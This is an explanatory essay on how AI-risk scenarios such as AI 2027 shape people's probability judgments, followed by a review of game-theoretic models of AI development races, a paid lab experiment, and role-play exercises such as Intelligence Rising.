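A claim can be likely even if every detailed story about it is unlikely. If there were thirty independent ways people could lose control of an AI system, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. But no single one would make a convincing story, because each probably wouldn't happen. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios favor outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

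Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps gives the chance of that particular story, so the result is easy to misuse against people who worry about AI. If a critic divided *AI 2027* into ten steps and multiplied their probabilities to get 11%, that would be the chance of the catastrophe it describes, not of AI catastrophe in general. If the Chinese spies fail to steal Agent-2, the race may continue anyway, and OpenBrain's AI may still turn out to be misaligned. To estimate the chance of any AI catastrophe, the critic would need to keep only the steps that every route to it requires, and add the other routes.

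The same calculation applies to hopeful stories. If an AI company's safety depends on ten safeguards that all have to work, and each has a 90% chance of working given that the others do, the chance that at least one fails is about 65%. Part of the disagreement about AI risk is over whether disaster requires many things to go wrong together or safety requires many things to go right.

The details of a story need support even when its general claim is sound. In the essay *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky interrupts a futurist's story about China and an arms race to ask how the futurist knows that the country will be China. A forecast that some country will enter a race is easier to defend than one that names the country, and a forecast of what that country's spies will steal is harder to defend than either.

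### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event can make people think it more likely, even without being told a story, though not consistently. In Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), 97 undergraduates imagined the result of the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning, though they had learned nothing new about the voters. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major postseason game, but they didn't predict a better record.

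Some of Carroll's students also had to explain why the imagined event happened, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once it has become easy to imagine, an example of what psychologists call the availability heuristic. This explanation fits the heart attack experiment less well, because the causal link produced much of the effect there. But anyone who imagines Carter winning probably imagines some reason for it too.

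Koehler's review of experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), found that people who imagine or explain a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler attributes this to people temporarily assuming the possibility is true and judging how well it fits what they know. The assumption changes what information they look for and how they interpret evidence, so they give the alternatives less consideration. Readers of a long scenario make this kind of assumption from the first page, because they have to accept each event to follow the next one.

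Imagining the alternatives too, as scenario consultants advise business clients to do, can make all of them seem more likely. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this approach on political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), asking them to work through different ways in which Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the probabilities that the experts gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they must if exactly one outcome will happen. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had raised the probabilities of futures they explored without lowering others to compensate.

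The inflation may not be even, and the most vivid outcome may have gained the most. If it were even, dividing each rating by 1.58 would correct it, and an outcome rated at 40% would fall to about 25%.

The exercise also led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence of a mistake than the 158% total, which is wrong whatever happens to Canada, because an event that didn't happen may have come close to happening. Canada held together, but Quebec's 1995 independence referendum failed by only about one percentage point.

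Tetlock divides experts into "foxes," who are open-minded, and "hedgehogs," who apply a favorite theory to everything. Foxes usually forecast better. In this experiment, however, the foxes who specialized in the country did worst, while the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing strange possibilities protected them. The same problem could arise with a scenario like *AI 2027*, whose most careful readers are likely to be open-minded people who know the subject.

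Scenario thinking can help if it is disciplined. Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that trained some of its volunteers in scenario development and others in probabilistic reasoning. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes this training, which took less than an hour a year, as a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their judgments. The volunteers trained in scenario development learned about assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases. They also learned to make the probabilities of all options add up to 100%, which Tetlock's experts had failed to do.

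### What people come to believe from fiction

A scenario like *AI 2027* mixes real trends with invented events, and readers may later forget which were which. In three experiments reported in *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), people read short stories containing information about the real world, then used what they had picked up to answer a general knowledge test. This helps when the story is right, but readers also often repeat a story's errors on a later test, such as a passing mention of Louisville as the capital of Kentucky (the capital is Frankfort).

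Warning readers about errors in a story doesn't reliably protect them. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students who had been told that the stories contained errors relied on those errors just as much as students who hadn't. Simpler stories, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes, didn't help either. A third experiment reduced students' reliance on the errors but didn't eliminate it. Knowing the subject isn't a reliable defense. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) found that people picked up errors from stories even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest level of confidence.

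Someone who read that OpenBrain made progress 50% faster, alongside real data on computing power, could easily remember the figure a year later as a measurement. Stating the scenario's purpose or putting a disclaimer at the top might not prevent this. But the experiments used small facts that nobody has a reason to dispute, so they don't show that readers would accept "AI will kill everyone by 2030" as easily as a false claim about the capital of Kentucky.

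On political questions, the effects of fiction look weaker and less predictable. Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons call them "killer robots," and their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears from the movies. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether the term and science fiction affect people's attitudes in a survey experiment, published in 2018, with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They report on the political science site Good Authority that calling the weapons killer robots made no difference to attitudes, as an earlier survey by Carpenter had also found. They also asked people which science fiction films and shows they had seen, putting this question before the ones about weapons for half the sample and after them for the other half. Reminding people of the films first had no significant effect overall.

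In Young and Carpenter's study, people who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and a reminder of such films strengthened the opposition of the most devoted viewers. But people who already distrusted machines may have chosen to watch more of the films. The reminder's effect is better evidence because Young and Carpenter controlled who got the reminder, but it appeared in only a small part of the sample.

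Fiction can also affect people's values without affecting their forecasts. Three experiments in *It’s the End of the World and They Know It* found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but didn't reduce their trust in politics. A story about an AI takeover might change what someone thinks is justified to prevent one without changing how likely they think it is.

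None of these studies measured how a long AI scenario changes readers' estimates of the risk. The Istanbul forecasters judged a single sentence. A scenario that takes hours to read contains more details for readers to imagine, but skeptical readers can also find more to object to.

### The case for thinking about possibilities

If stories distort people's probability estimates, analysts could try using stories without estimating probabilities. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) examine this idea for AI and national security in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper. Security analysts traditionally weigh possible events by probability and impact, much as insurers do, but this works badly when nobody knows the probabilities. Analysts may round a small probability down to zero, and they tend to list only problems they already know about. Precise estimates can also embarrass the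 people who make them. Montgomery and Nelson recall that Yudkowsky once put a 90% chance on human-level AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, and later called his statement "complete gibberish."

The alternative is what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, which means asking how bad an event would be and what it would involve without first asking how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson's best example is Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. It exposed a shortage of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal officials. These lessons are useful even if a smallpox attack is extremely unlikely, because the same weaknesses would do harm in other epidemics. An AI exercise could be useful in the same way if it revealed, for example, that no official had the authority to shut down a dangerous system.

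People who refuse to estimate probabilities tend to form impressions of them anyway. Montgomery and Nelson expect several biases to affect these impressions. Planners may anchor on one scenario and keep their later judgments close to it. Events that resemble their own experience seem more plausible to them. Frightening scenarios can make them neglect probability altogether, and AI doomsday stories are especially likely to do this. The extreme case is the "one percent doctrine," under which officials treat a threat with a 1% chance of being real as if it were certain. Montgomery and Nelson connect the doctrine to the American fixation on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. No government could apply it consistently, because there are far too many 1% threats to treat them all as certain.

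Collections of scenarios can mislead too. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding, published in 1989, that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. A planner who read through them might have mistaken the repetition for agreement about the danger. Some of the analysts may have been studying the worst case, which is reasonable, but then the 90% reflects only what they chose to study. Similarly, if most published stories about AI start with a race between the United States and China, that is no better evidence that such a race is likely.

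To limit these problems, Montgomery and Nelson suggest commissioning varied scenarios, including dull ones, and changing as little of the present as possible. They would rule out stories that depend on machine learning methods that don't exist yet, or on organizations adopting AI quickly and perfectly. Ruling out quick, perfect adoption is sensible, because organizations usually adopt new technology slowly. The drawback of ruling out new methods is that they keep appearing, so the scenarios would miss any surprise that comes from one.

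### Events that nobody has imagined

People can also make the opposite mistake and give too little probability to events they have never thought of. Dark speculation is meant to correct this. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021) quotes Thomas Schelling's remark that no one, however imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him." For such events, even a badly exaggerated scenario can be better than none. Herman Kahn hoped that scenarios would give planners "ersatz experience" of situations without precedent, such as nuclear war.

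Before the September 11 attacks, according to Montgomery and Nelson, the FBI and the aviation authorities had received warnings that someone might use aircraft as weapons, but had not acted because they found the plot highly unlikely. Tom Clancy had even put a plane crashing into the Capitol in a novel. The official investigation nonetheless blamed a "failure of imagination." Similarly, Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) notes that the United States and other countries failed to anticipate the COVID-19 pandemic despite many reports and war games that had warned of one.

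A forecaster who wants to avoid both mistakes can list several quite different routes to an outcome, estimate the probability of each, and reserve some probability for routes that aren't on the list. The probabilities Tetlock's experts gave to the futures they had imagined for Canada added up to 158%, which left none for any others.

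## What do simple mathematical models of an AI race show?

In the simplest race model, two players each choose whether to hold back or race. A table can show their payoffs, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 each | 1 for you, 4 for the rival |
| You race | 4 for you, 1 for the rival | 2 each |

Racing earns you 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races, so you do better by racing in either case. Both players therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the logic behind the common argument that "we" have to build advanced AI quickly because otherwise "they" will. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a similar table to argue against that reasoning, and warns readers to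 rely only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values.

### Adding a disaster to the table

Nothing in this table can go wrong for everyone at once. Suppose instead that any race, whether one player runs or both do, ends with probability p in a shared disaster worth 0 to each of them. Every payoff that involves racing then shrinks by a factor of 1 − p. Racing against a rival who holds back is now worth 4 × (1 − p), which is less than 3 once p is above 25%. At p = 40% the table looks like this:

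| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 each | 0.6 for you, 2.4 for the rival |
| You race | 2.4 for you, 0.6 for the rival | 1.2 each |

If you expect the rival to hold back, you do better by holding back too, which gets you 3 rather than 2.4. If you expect the rival to race, you do better by racing, which gets you 1.2 rather than 0.6. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each leave to chase a hare.

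With this one added assumption, racing is no longer inevitable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. At p = 40%, holding back is the better choice if you think the rival is more likely than not to do the same. At p = 30%, you would need to be about 78% confident that the rival will hold back, and at p = 70%, only about 14%.

Even a terrible disaster may not stop the race by itself. If the disaster is worth −96 instead of 0, restraint becomes stable as soon as p passes 1%, but mutual racing is still stable too. Once the rival is racing, you face the same chance of the same disaster whether you race or not, so the disaster lowers the value of both options equally and can't affect your choice between them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds a larger model around this cancellation and concludes that the size of the catastrophe doesn't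 affect whether a developer waits or deploys. In the table above, that is true only for a player who is sure the rival will race.

The cancellation also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer independently has a chance p of causing disaster, two racers avoid disaster with probability (1 − p)². Joining a race is then worth 2 × (1 − p)², compared with 1 − p for staying out, so staying out is better when p is above 50%. Racing is the only stable outcome when p is below 25%, both racing and restraint are stable when p is between 25% and 50%, and only restraint is stable when p is above 50%.

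People who disagree about whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma may therefore just disagree about p. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, lets readers set their own probability of doom with sliders. But once a game includes probabilities, the sizes of the payoffs matter too, not just their order. The 25% threshold came from comparing 3 with 4, and if racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold would be 70%.

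### Racing to the Precipice

In the table a player can only race or not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how much safety to give up. Their model has five rules:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
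3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Enmity, e, measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory. At e = 0 the teams don't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other important quantity is μ, the largest possible gap in capability between teams. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, so if μ is 0.1, the weakest team can easily overtake the strongest by doing so. If μ is 10, dropping precautions will rarely change who wins.

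Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The gap is the difference between those capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it has to work out what would tempt the other team to overtake it.

- If the laggard lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard gets 1 − e when it does. That is worth s × (1 − e).
- To overtake, the laggard must make up the gap by cutting its safety to just below s − gap. If it wins, its own AI works with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − gap.
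- Overtaking pays if s − gap is more than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > gap/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety at gap/e, capped at 1. With a gap of 0.3 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. Although the laggard never builds anything in this model, how close it is to the leader affects how much risk the leader takes.

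The overall risk is the average risk across all the capability gaps that chance might produce. At maximum enmity with μ = 1, two random capabilities between 0 and 1 are on average 1/3 apart, so the leader's average safety is 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3. At the same enmity with μ = 2, the gap is more than 1 in a quarter of cases, and the leader then takes no risk. In the other three quarters, the average gap is 4/9, so the average risk is 5/9. The overall risk is therefore 3/4 × 5/9 = 5/12, or about 42%. The general formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives the same two answers.

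### What the teams know, and how many there are

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that knowledge can be dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases: teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own; teams that know only their own; and teams that know everyone's. These are the risks that their formulas give for two teams:

| What the teams know | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
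|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability only | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Teams are safest in every column when they know nothing. Such a team has an even chance of winning and can't tell whether lowering its safety would change the result. If it lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then the change only adds that tiny amount to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is half the amount. The team therefore chooses s = μ/(2e), where the gain equals the loss, or total safety if that number is above 1.

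Whether the race is more dangerous when teams know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is dangerous if the second team is close behind the first. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close, so secrecy is safer in the middle column. With less enmity and a small μ, as in the last column, openness is safer.

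Adding teams usually raises the risk. When capabilities are public, the average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1) for n teams. At μ = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to five shrinks this gap from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the risk from 67% to 83%. The exception is when capabilities are private and μ is large. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, five teams are slightly safer than two (a 4.0% risk against 4.7%), because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

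### Robustness analysis

It is unrealistic to assume that laboratories draw their capabilities from a uniform distribution, so it matters whether these results hold under other assumptions. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins proposed a way to test this kind of robustness in models of ecosystems. Every such model is false in some respects, so he compared models that were false in different respects and trusted the results they had in common.

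In 2006 the philosopher Michael Weisberg broke the procedure into steps. Researchers first look for a result that several models share, then for the common structure that produces it. They then claim that if this structure is present, the result will follow, other things being equal. Finally, they keep changing the remaining details to see when the claim fails.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that a group of models may agree because they share a false assumption. This is a serious worry for AI race models, because several of the later ones build directly on *Racing to the Precipice* and nearly all of them assume that safety work slows a developer down. If safety work made AI systems more useful and so easier to sell, the central trade-off would be much weaker in all of these models.

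### Luck, rivals and gaps

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to this model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A team's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, at a rate they call decisiveness. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. The 2013 model is the case in which decisiveness is infinite.

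More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because taking less care increases a team's chance of winning by more. As before, teams that know nothing about capability are always at least as safe as teams that know their own. But the comparison between secrecy and openness changes. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, secrecy is safer when decisiveness is above about 6, and openness is safer below that. When luck matters, two closely matched teams that can see each other's capability know that carelessness would gain them little, so they become careful, whereas under secrecy weak teams keep taking risks.

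Whether a government should want laboratories to publish what their systems can do therefore depends on decisiveness, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is difficult to quantify. They support their account with historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By the time the Americans learned otherwise, in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy had made the country that was ahead race as if it were behind. By contrast, openness started a close race after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in full view. These cases illustrate how each effect could work, but they don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each situation.

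Enmity increases risk in this model too, whatever the states know. Risk also increases if the loser's dangerous tests can cause harm, because each state's own precautions then protect it less, so both states take fewer.

A model with a different design supports the result about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most tasks. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be a rational choice for a firm that expects the others to reach AGI anyway.

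A wide gap between the leader and the laggard is less reliable protection than *Racing to the Precipice* suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyzes when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safer. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap reduces risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high. Anyone who wants the leading country to extend its lead for the sake of safety is therefore assuming that its rival is not too hostile.

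### When rivals can respond to each other

In every version of the precipice model, teams choose their level of safety only once, whereas real companies can watch their rivals and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled this behavior after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up.

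The two firms in the model can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm stays below the threshold. Whenever that firm is above it, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and this risk can grow as the firm gets further above the threshold.

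Two evenly matched firms would be better off pacing themselves together if racing adds more to the yearly rate of disaster than to the growth rate of their profits. Suppose that their profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and by 5% a year if both advance only as fast as safety research does. If racing also brings a constant 5% yearly rate of disaster, the two options are equally good, and at a higher rate both firms would prefer pacing.

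As in the stag hunt, competitors may all prefer mutual restraint and still race. Fudenberg and Koh find the same three ranges as in the last version of the table. When the danger is low, racing is stable and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels of danger both are stable, and at high levels racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research and greater patience both favor restraint, but racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development at full speed.

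Openness helps in this model because secrecy makes cheating more tempting. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, a firm that breaks an understanding can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to the Precipice* excludes this effect because its teams have no chance to react. So the warning about too much information does not hold when luck matters enough or when rivals can respond.

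Countries can also find restraint attractive without trusting each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that they might accept a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In its model, a country that races cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.85 and gains a better chance of winning. The size of that gain depends on how uncertain the technology is. For two equal countries, racing against a rival that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 54% when the uncertainty parameter is 1, and to about 82% when it is 0.1. Giving up that much safety looks like a bad deal for four percentage points but may not for 32, so racing is again more attractive when it does more to decide the winner.

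### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategies have been earning more rather than calculating their best move, as companies might copy a successful competitor. Players race over many rounds for a large prize. Some always develop safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe players progress faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

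In a short race, where the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way, two thresholds determine whether regulation helps. The speed of unsafe development is v, where safe development has speed 1, and the chance of a setback is r.

The first threshold is the level of risk above which everyone would be better off if all players were safe. If all players are unsafe, they reach the prize v times as fast but keep it with probability 1 − r. Safety is therefore better for the group when v × (1 − r) < 1, that is, when r > 1 − 1/v.

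Above the second threshold, safe behavior spreads without help. Suppose a player is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe opponent. A safe player gets half the prize against a safe opponent and practically nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, with both amounts multiplied by v × (1 − r). Before that multiplication, the unsafe player's average payoff is three times the safe player's, so safe play does better when 3 × v × (1 − r) is less than 1, or r > 1 − 1/(3v).

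If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, players choose safety on their own, and regulation changes little. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off developing safely but end up developing unsafely, so regulation helps. Below 33%, unsafe development gives players higher average earnings, so forcing them to be safe makes them poorer. In very long races, safe strategies tend to win anyway, and Han and colleagues find conditions in which more risk-taking would raise average earnings.

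With more than two players, the lower threshold stays the same but the upper one rises, because safe players split the prize more ways while a lone unsafe player still takes all of it. Han and colleagues found that the results also hold when a setback hurts the other racers. But "social welfare" in the model is the racers' average payoff, so it leaves out any harm to the public. The finding that regulation does damage below 33% is therefore much less secure than the finding that there is a range where companies would benefit from rules they won't adopt individually.

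### Playing the race for money

All of these results are about players who follow equations. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to play a similar game online in pairs, and 340 finished it (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*).

Each volunteer ran a company for at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last. Choosing Safe moved the company forward one step, while choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could then lose everything, and the more often they had chosen Unsafe, as a share of rounds, the more likely this was. If they had always chosen it, the probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. Losers always kept their small earnings.

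The rules turn out to contain the tables from the start of this section. Take two players who each make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, the average length. Their expected points are:

| Maximum risk | Safe, rival Safe | Unsafe, rival Safe | Safe, rival Unsafe | Unsafe, rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

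For players who make the same choice in every round, Unsafe is better at 10% whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90% the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice and both do better if they choose Safe. At 90%, two Unsafe players lose almost everything. People can switch between rounds, which makes the game more complicated, but the incentives clearly differed a great deal between groups.

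The players' behavior changed much less. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The data supported neither of the two main predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which were that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

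Even the difference between 64% and 56% is hard to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. About 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups differed in more than the level of risk.

The clearest pattern came from an unplanned analysis. People's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high when their opponent had just chosen it. This fits the stag hunt, where the best choice depends on what you expect the other side to do, but it also fits simple imitation or resentment.

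The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate is that those further behind were less likely to choose it again.

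The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every group had a rival and the same prize for beating it. Testing that would require a group that developed the technology alone. Volunteers who risk £2 of winnings also have far less at stake than a company that could endanger millions of people. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to AI systems in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They say the game is useful because researchers can change one condition at a time, though it doesn't fully represent a real AI company.

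### What the models can support

None of these models gives a probability that a real AI race will end in disaster. The 2/3 in *Racing to the Precipice* comes from setting μ and e to 1, and nobody has measured either parameter for OpenAI or China. The danger is also an assumption, built into the rule that less safety means more disasters, so the equations are not evidence against the view that advanced AI will be easy to control.

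The models support the conditional claim that if being first is valuable and precautions take time, rivals who dread each other's success will take fewer precautions than friendlier ones. This result holds in enough different models that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats underinvestment in safety by competitors as a familiar mechanism and focuses on the size of the effect. The claim that racing is inevitable is much weaker, because it depends on a low risk of shared disaster or a firm expectation that the other side will race.

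The models also show what would be worth measuring: how many weeks a company loses by testing a system properly, how often the company with a small lead finishes first, and whether a rival would notice a secret training run in time to respond. The answers would let a reader say which model is closest to the real situation. Without any of them, a reader has good reason to distrust anyone who is sure which model that is.

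A model with unrealistic assumptions can still be useful if it states them, because explicit assumptions are easier to correct. Joshua Epstein, who builds computer simulations of societies, argued in "Why Model?" (2008) that anyone who predicts how a policy will turn out is already using a model, but one in their head, where nobody can inspect its assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* stated that the highest score always wins, so ten years later Emery-Xu and colleagues could replace that one rule and find out where the warning about openness stops being true. A senator's hunch that secrecy is safer would be much harder to test this way.

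Changing the numbers in these models tests only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. Nearly all the models treat a company or a country as a single player with one goal. They leave out engineers who might leak a memo and ministers who disagree with each other, so a critic can't change a number to see what difference such people make. Role-play exercises have participants play these roles.

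## What happened when people role-played an AI race?

In a role-play exercise, players acting as a president, a defense secretary and the head of an AI lab can argue and change their minds partway through. Three programs have published accounts of such exercises about advanced AI: Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's exercise based on *AI 2027*, and RAND's series of simulated White House meetings.

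### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising grew out of free-form events in the late 2010s. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* describes more than 30 of them, with between 3 and 70 participants. Players took roles such as a health ministry, a robotics company or the European Union, and could try anything they had time for. A game lasted four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. The facilitator decided the outcome of every action, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. The designers wanted actions to be realistic but not timid. As a rule of thumb, about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening in reality. If everyone always made the most likely move, the game would leave out the surprising things that real governments sometimes do.

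In one game in Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a mostly contented public receiving a universal basic income, and China about to send 10,000 people to live on Mars. Sources had told the *New York Times* that someone had built AGI, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. The facilitator supplied the effects of the players' actions, so the 17.1% is not an economic forecast.

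The designers found it hard to identify patterns across these games because players had so much freedom. In 2019 they developed a tabletop version with set roles and rules. Eight players formed four teams of two: the American president and secretary of defense, the Chinese president and minister of national defense, Alphabet's chief executive and head of AI, and Tencent's chief executive and head of AI. Later games kept two states and two companies, though the companies could change.

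A turn goes roughly like this:

1. The facilitator describes the state of the world, including whatever the last turn's actions led to.
2. The teams negotiate. A government might offer a company money in return for early access to its research, or two governments might discuss a treaty.
3. Each team chooses two policy actions. A government might regulate AI products, for example, while a company might lobby against the regulation.
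4. Each team allocates its research effort. It can work toward the next technology on a chart that shows which technologies unlock which others, or it can turn a technology it already has into products and capabilities.
5. Each team decides what to announce and what to do in secret.
6. The facilitator works out the results, and the next turn begins.

In the 2019 version, research requires a scarce resource called "talent," and a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts into a project. Suppose, for illustration, that a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. A project with three units of talent would then succeed about 42% of the time (1 − (5/6)³), and one with six units about 67% of the time. Hiring away a rival's talent therefore raises a team's own chances and lowers the rival's. The designers made talent scarce to create tension that would push players toward creative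 solutions. They also added a "world chaos" measure of AI's harmful side effects, including the possibility that excitement about AI distracts governments from inequality or climate change.

The teams are working toward AI that would transform the world. If someone builds it, a final dice roll decides whether it is safe.

The main evidence from the tabletop version is the 2024 study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which the journal *Futures* published in 2025. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. Three facilitators identified twelve recurring patterns from their recollections, which they pooled in a structured session, and from forms that people had filled in for 17 of the games.

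Simple race models leave out several of these patterns. Teams spied on each other, and losing teams sometimes attacked. Companies sided with their own governments, which turned a four-team game into a contest between two national blocs. More than one team could build the most advanced AI, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* allows exactly one winner. Any cooperation was mostly imposed from above rather than arranged by the developers themselves.

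The attacks matter most for the earlier argument about whether a large lead is safe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that is far behind is harmless because it can only cut its own precautions, and that won't be enough to win. In Intelligence Rising, a team that is far behind can use force. If real states would do the same, a wide lead could be dangerous, since a country with no hope of catching up has more reason to attack before its rival finishes. The games don't show how likely that is, but they show that someone who is losing may think of attacking, and a modeler could add that option to the equations.

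These patterns are the facilitators' impressions, not counts of outcomes. If the losing side attacked in only one game in ten, there would still be about four attacks in 43 games, enough for a facilitator to remember attacks as a recurring pattern. Facilitators are also more likely to remember a game that ended in a missile strike than one in which everyone signed an agreement. For the 26 games without forms, their memories were the only source. The facilitators had also decided what the players' actions led to, so they were partly remembering their own decisions.

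The designers knew from the start that results depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. They tried to correct for this by ending each game with a discussion in which players learned about any hidden moves and recorded any disagreement with the facilitator's rulings. The organizers have also promised a survey of participants, which could show whether those who played the losing governments remember deciding to attack or remember the facilitator leaving them few other options.

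### The AI Futures Project's exercise

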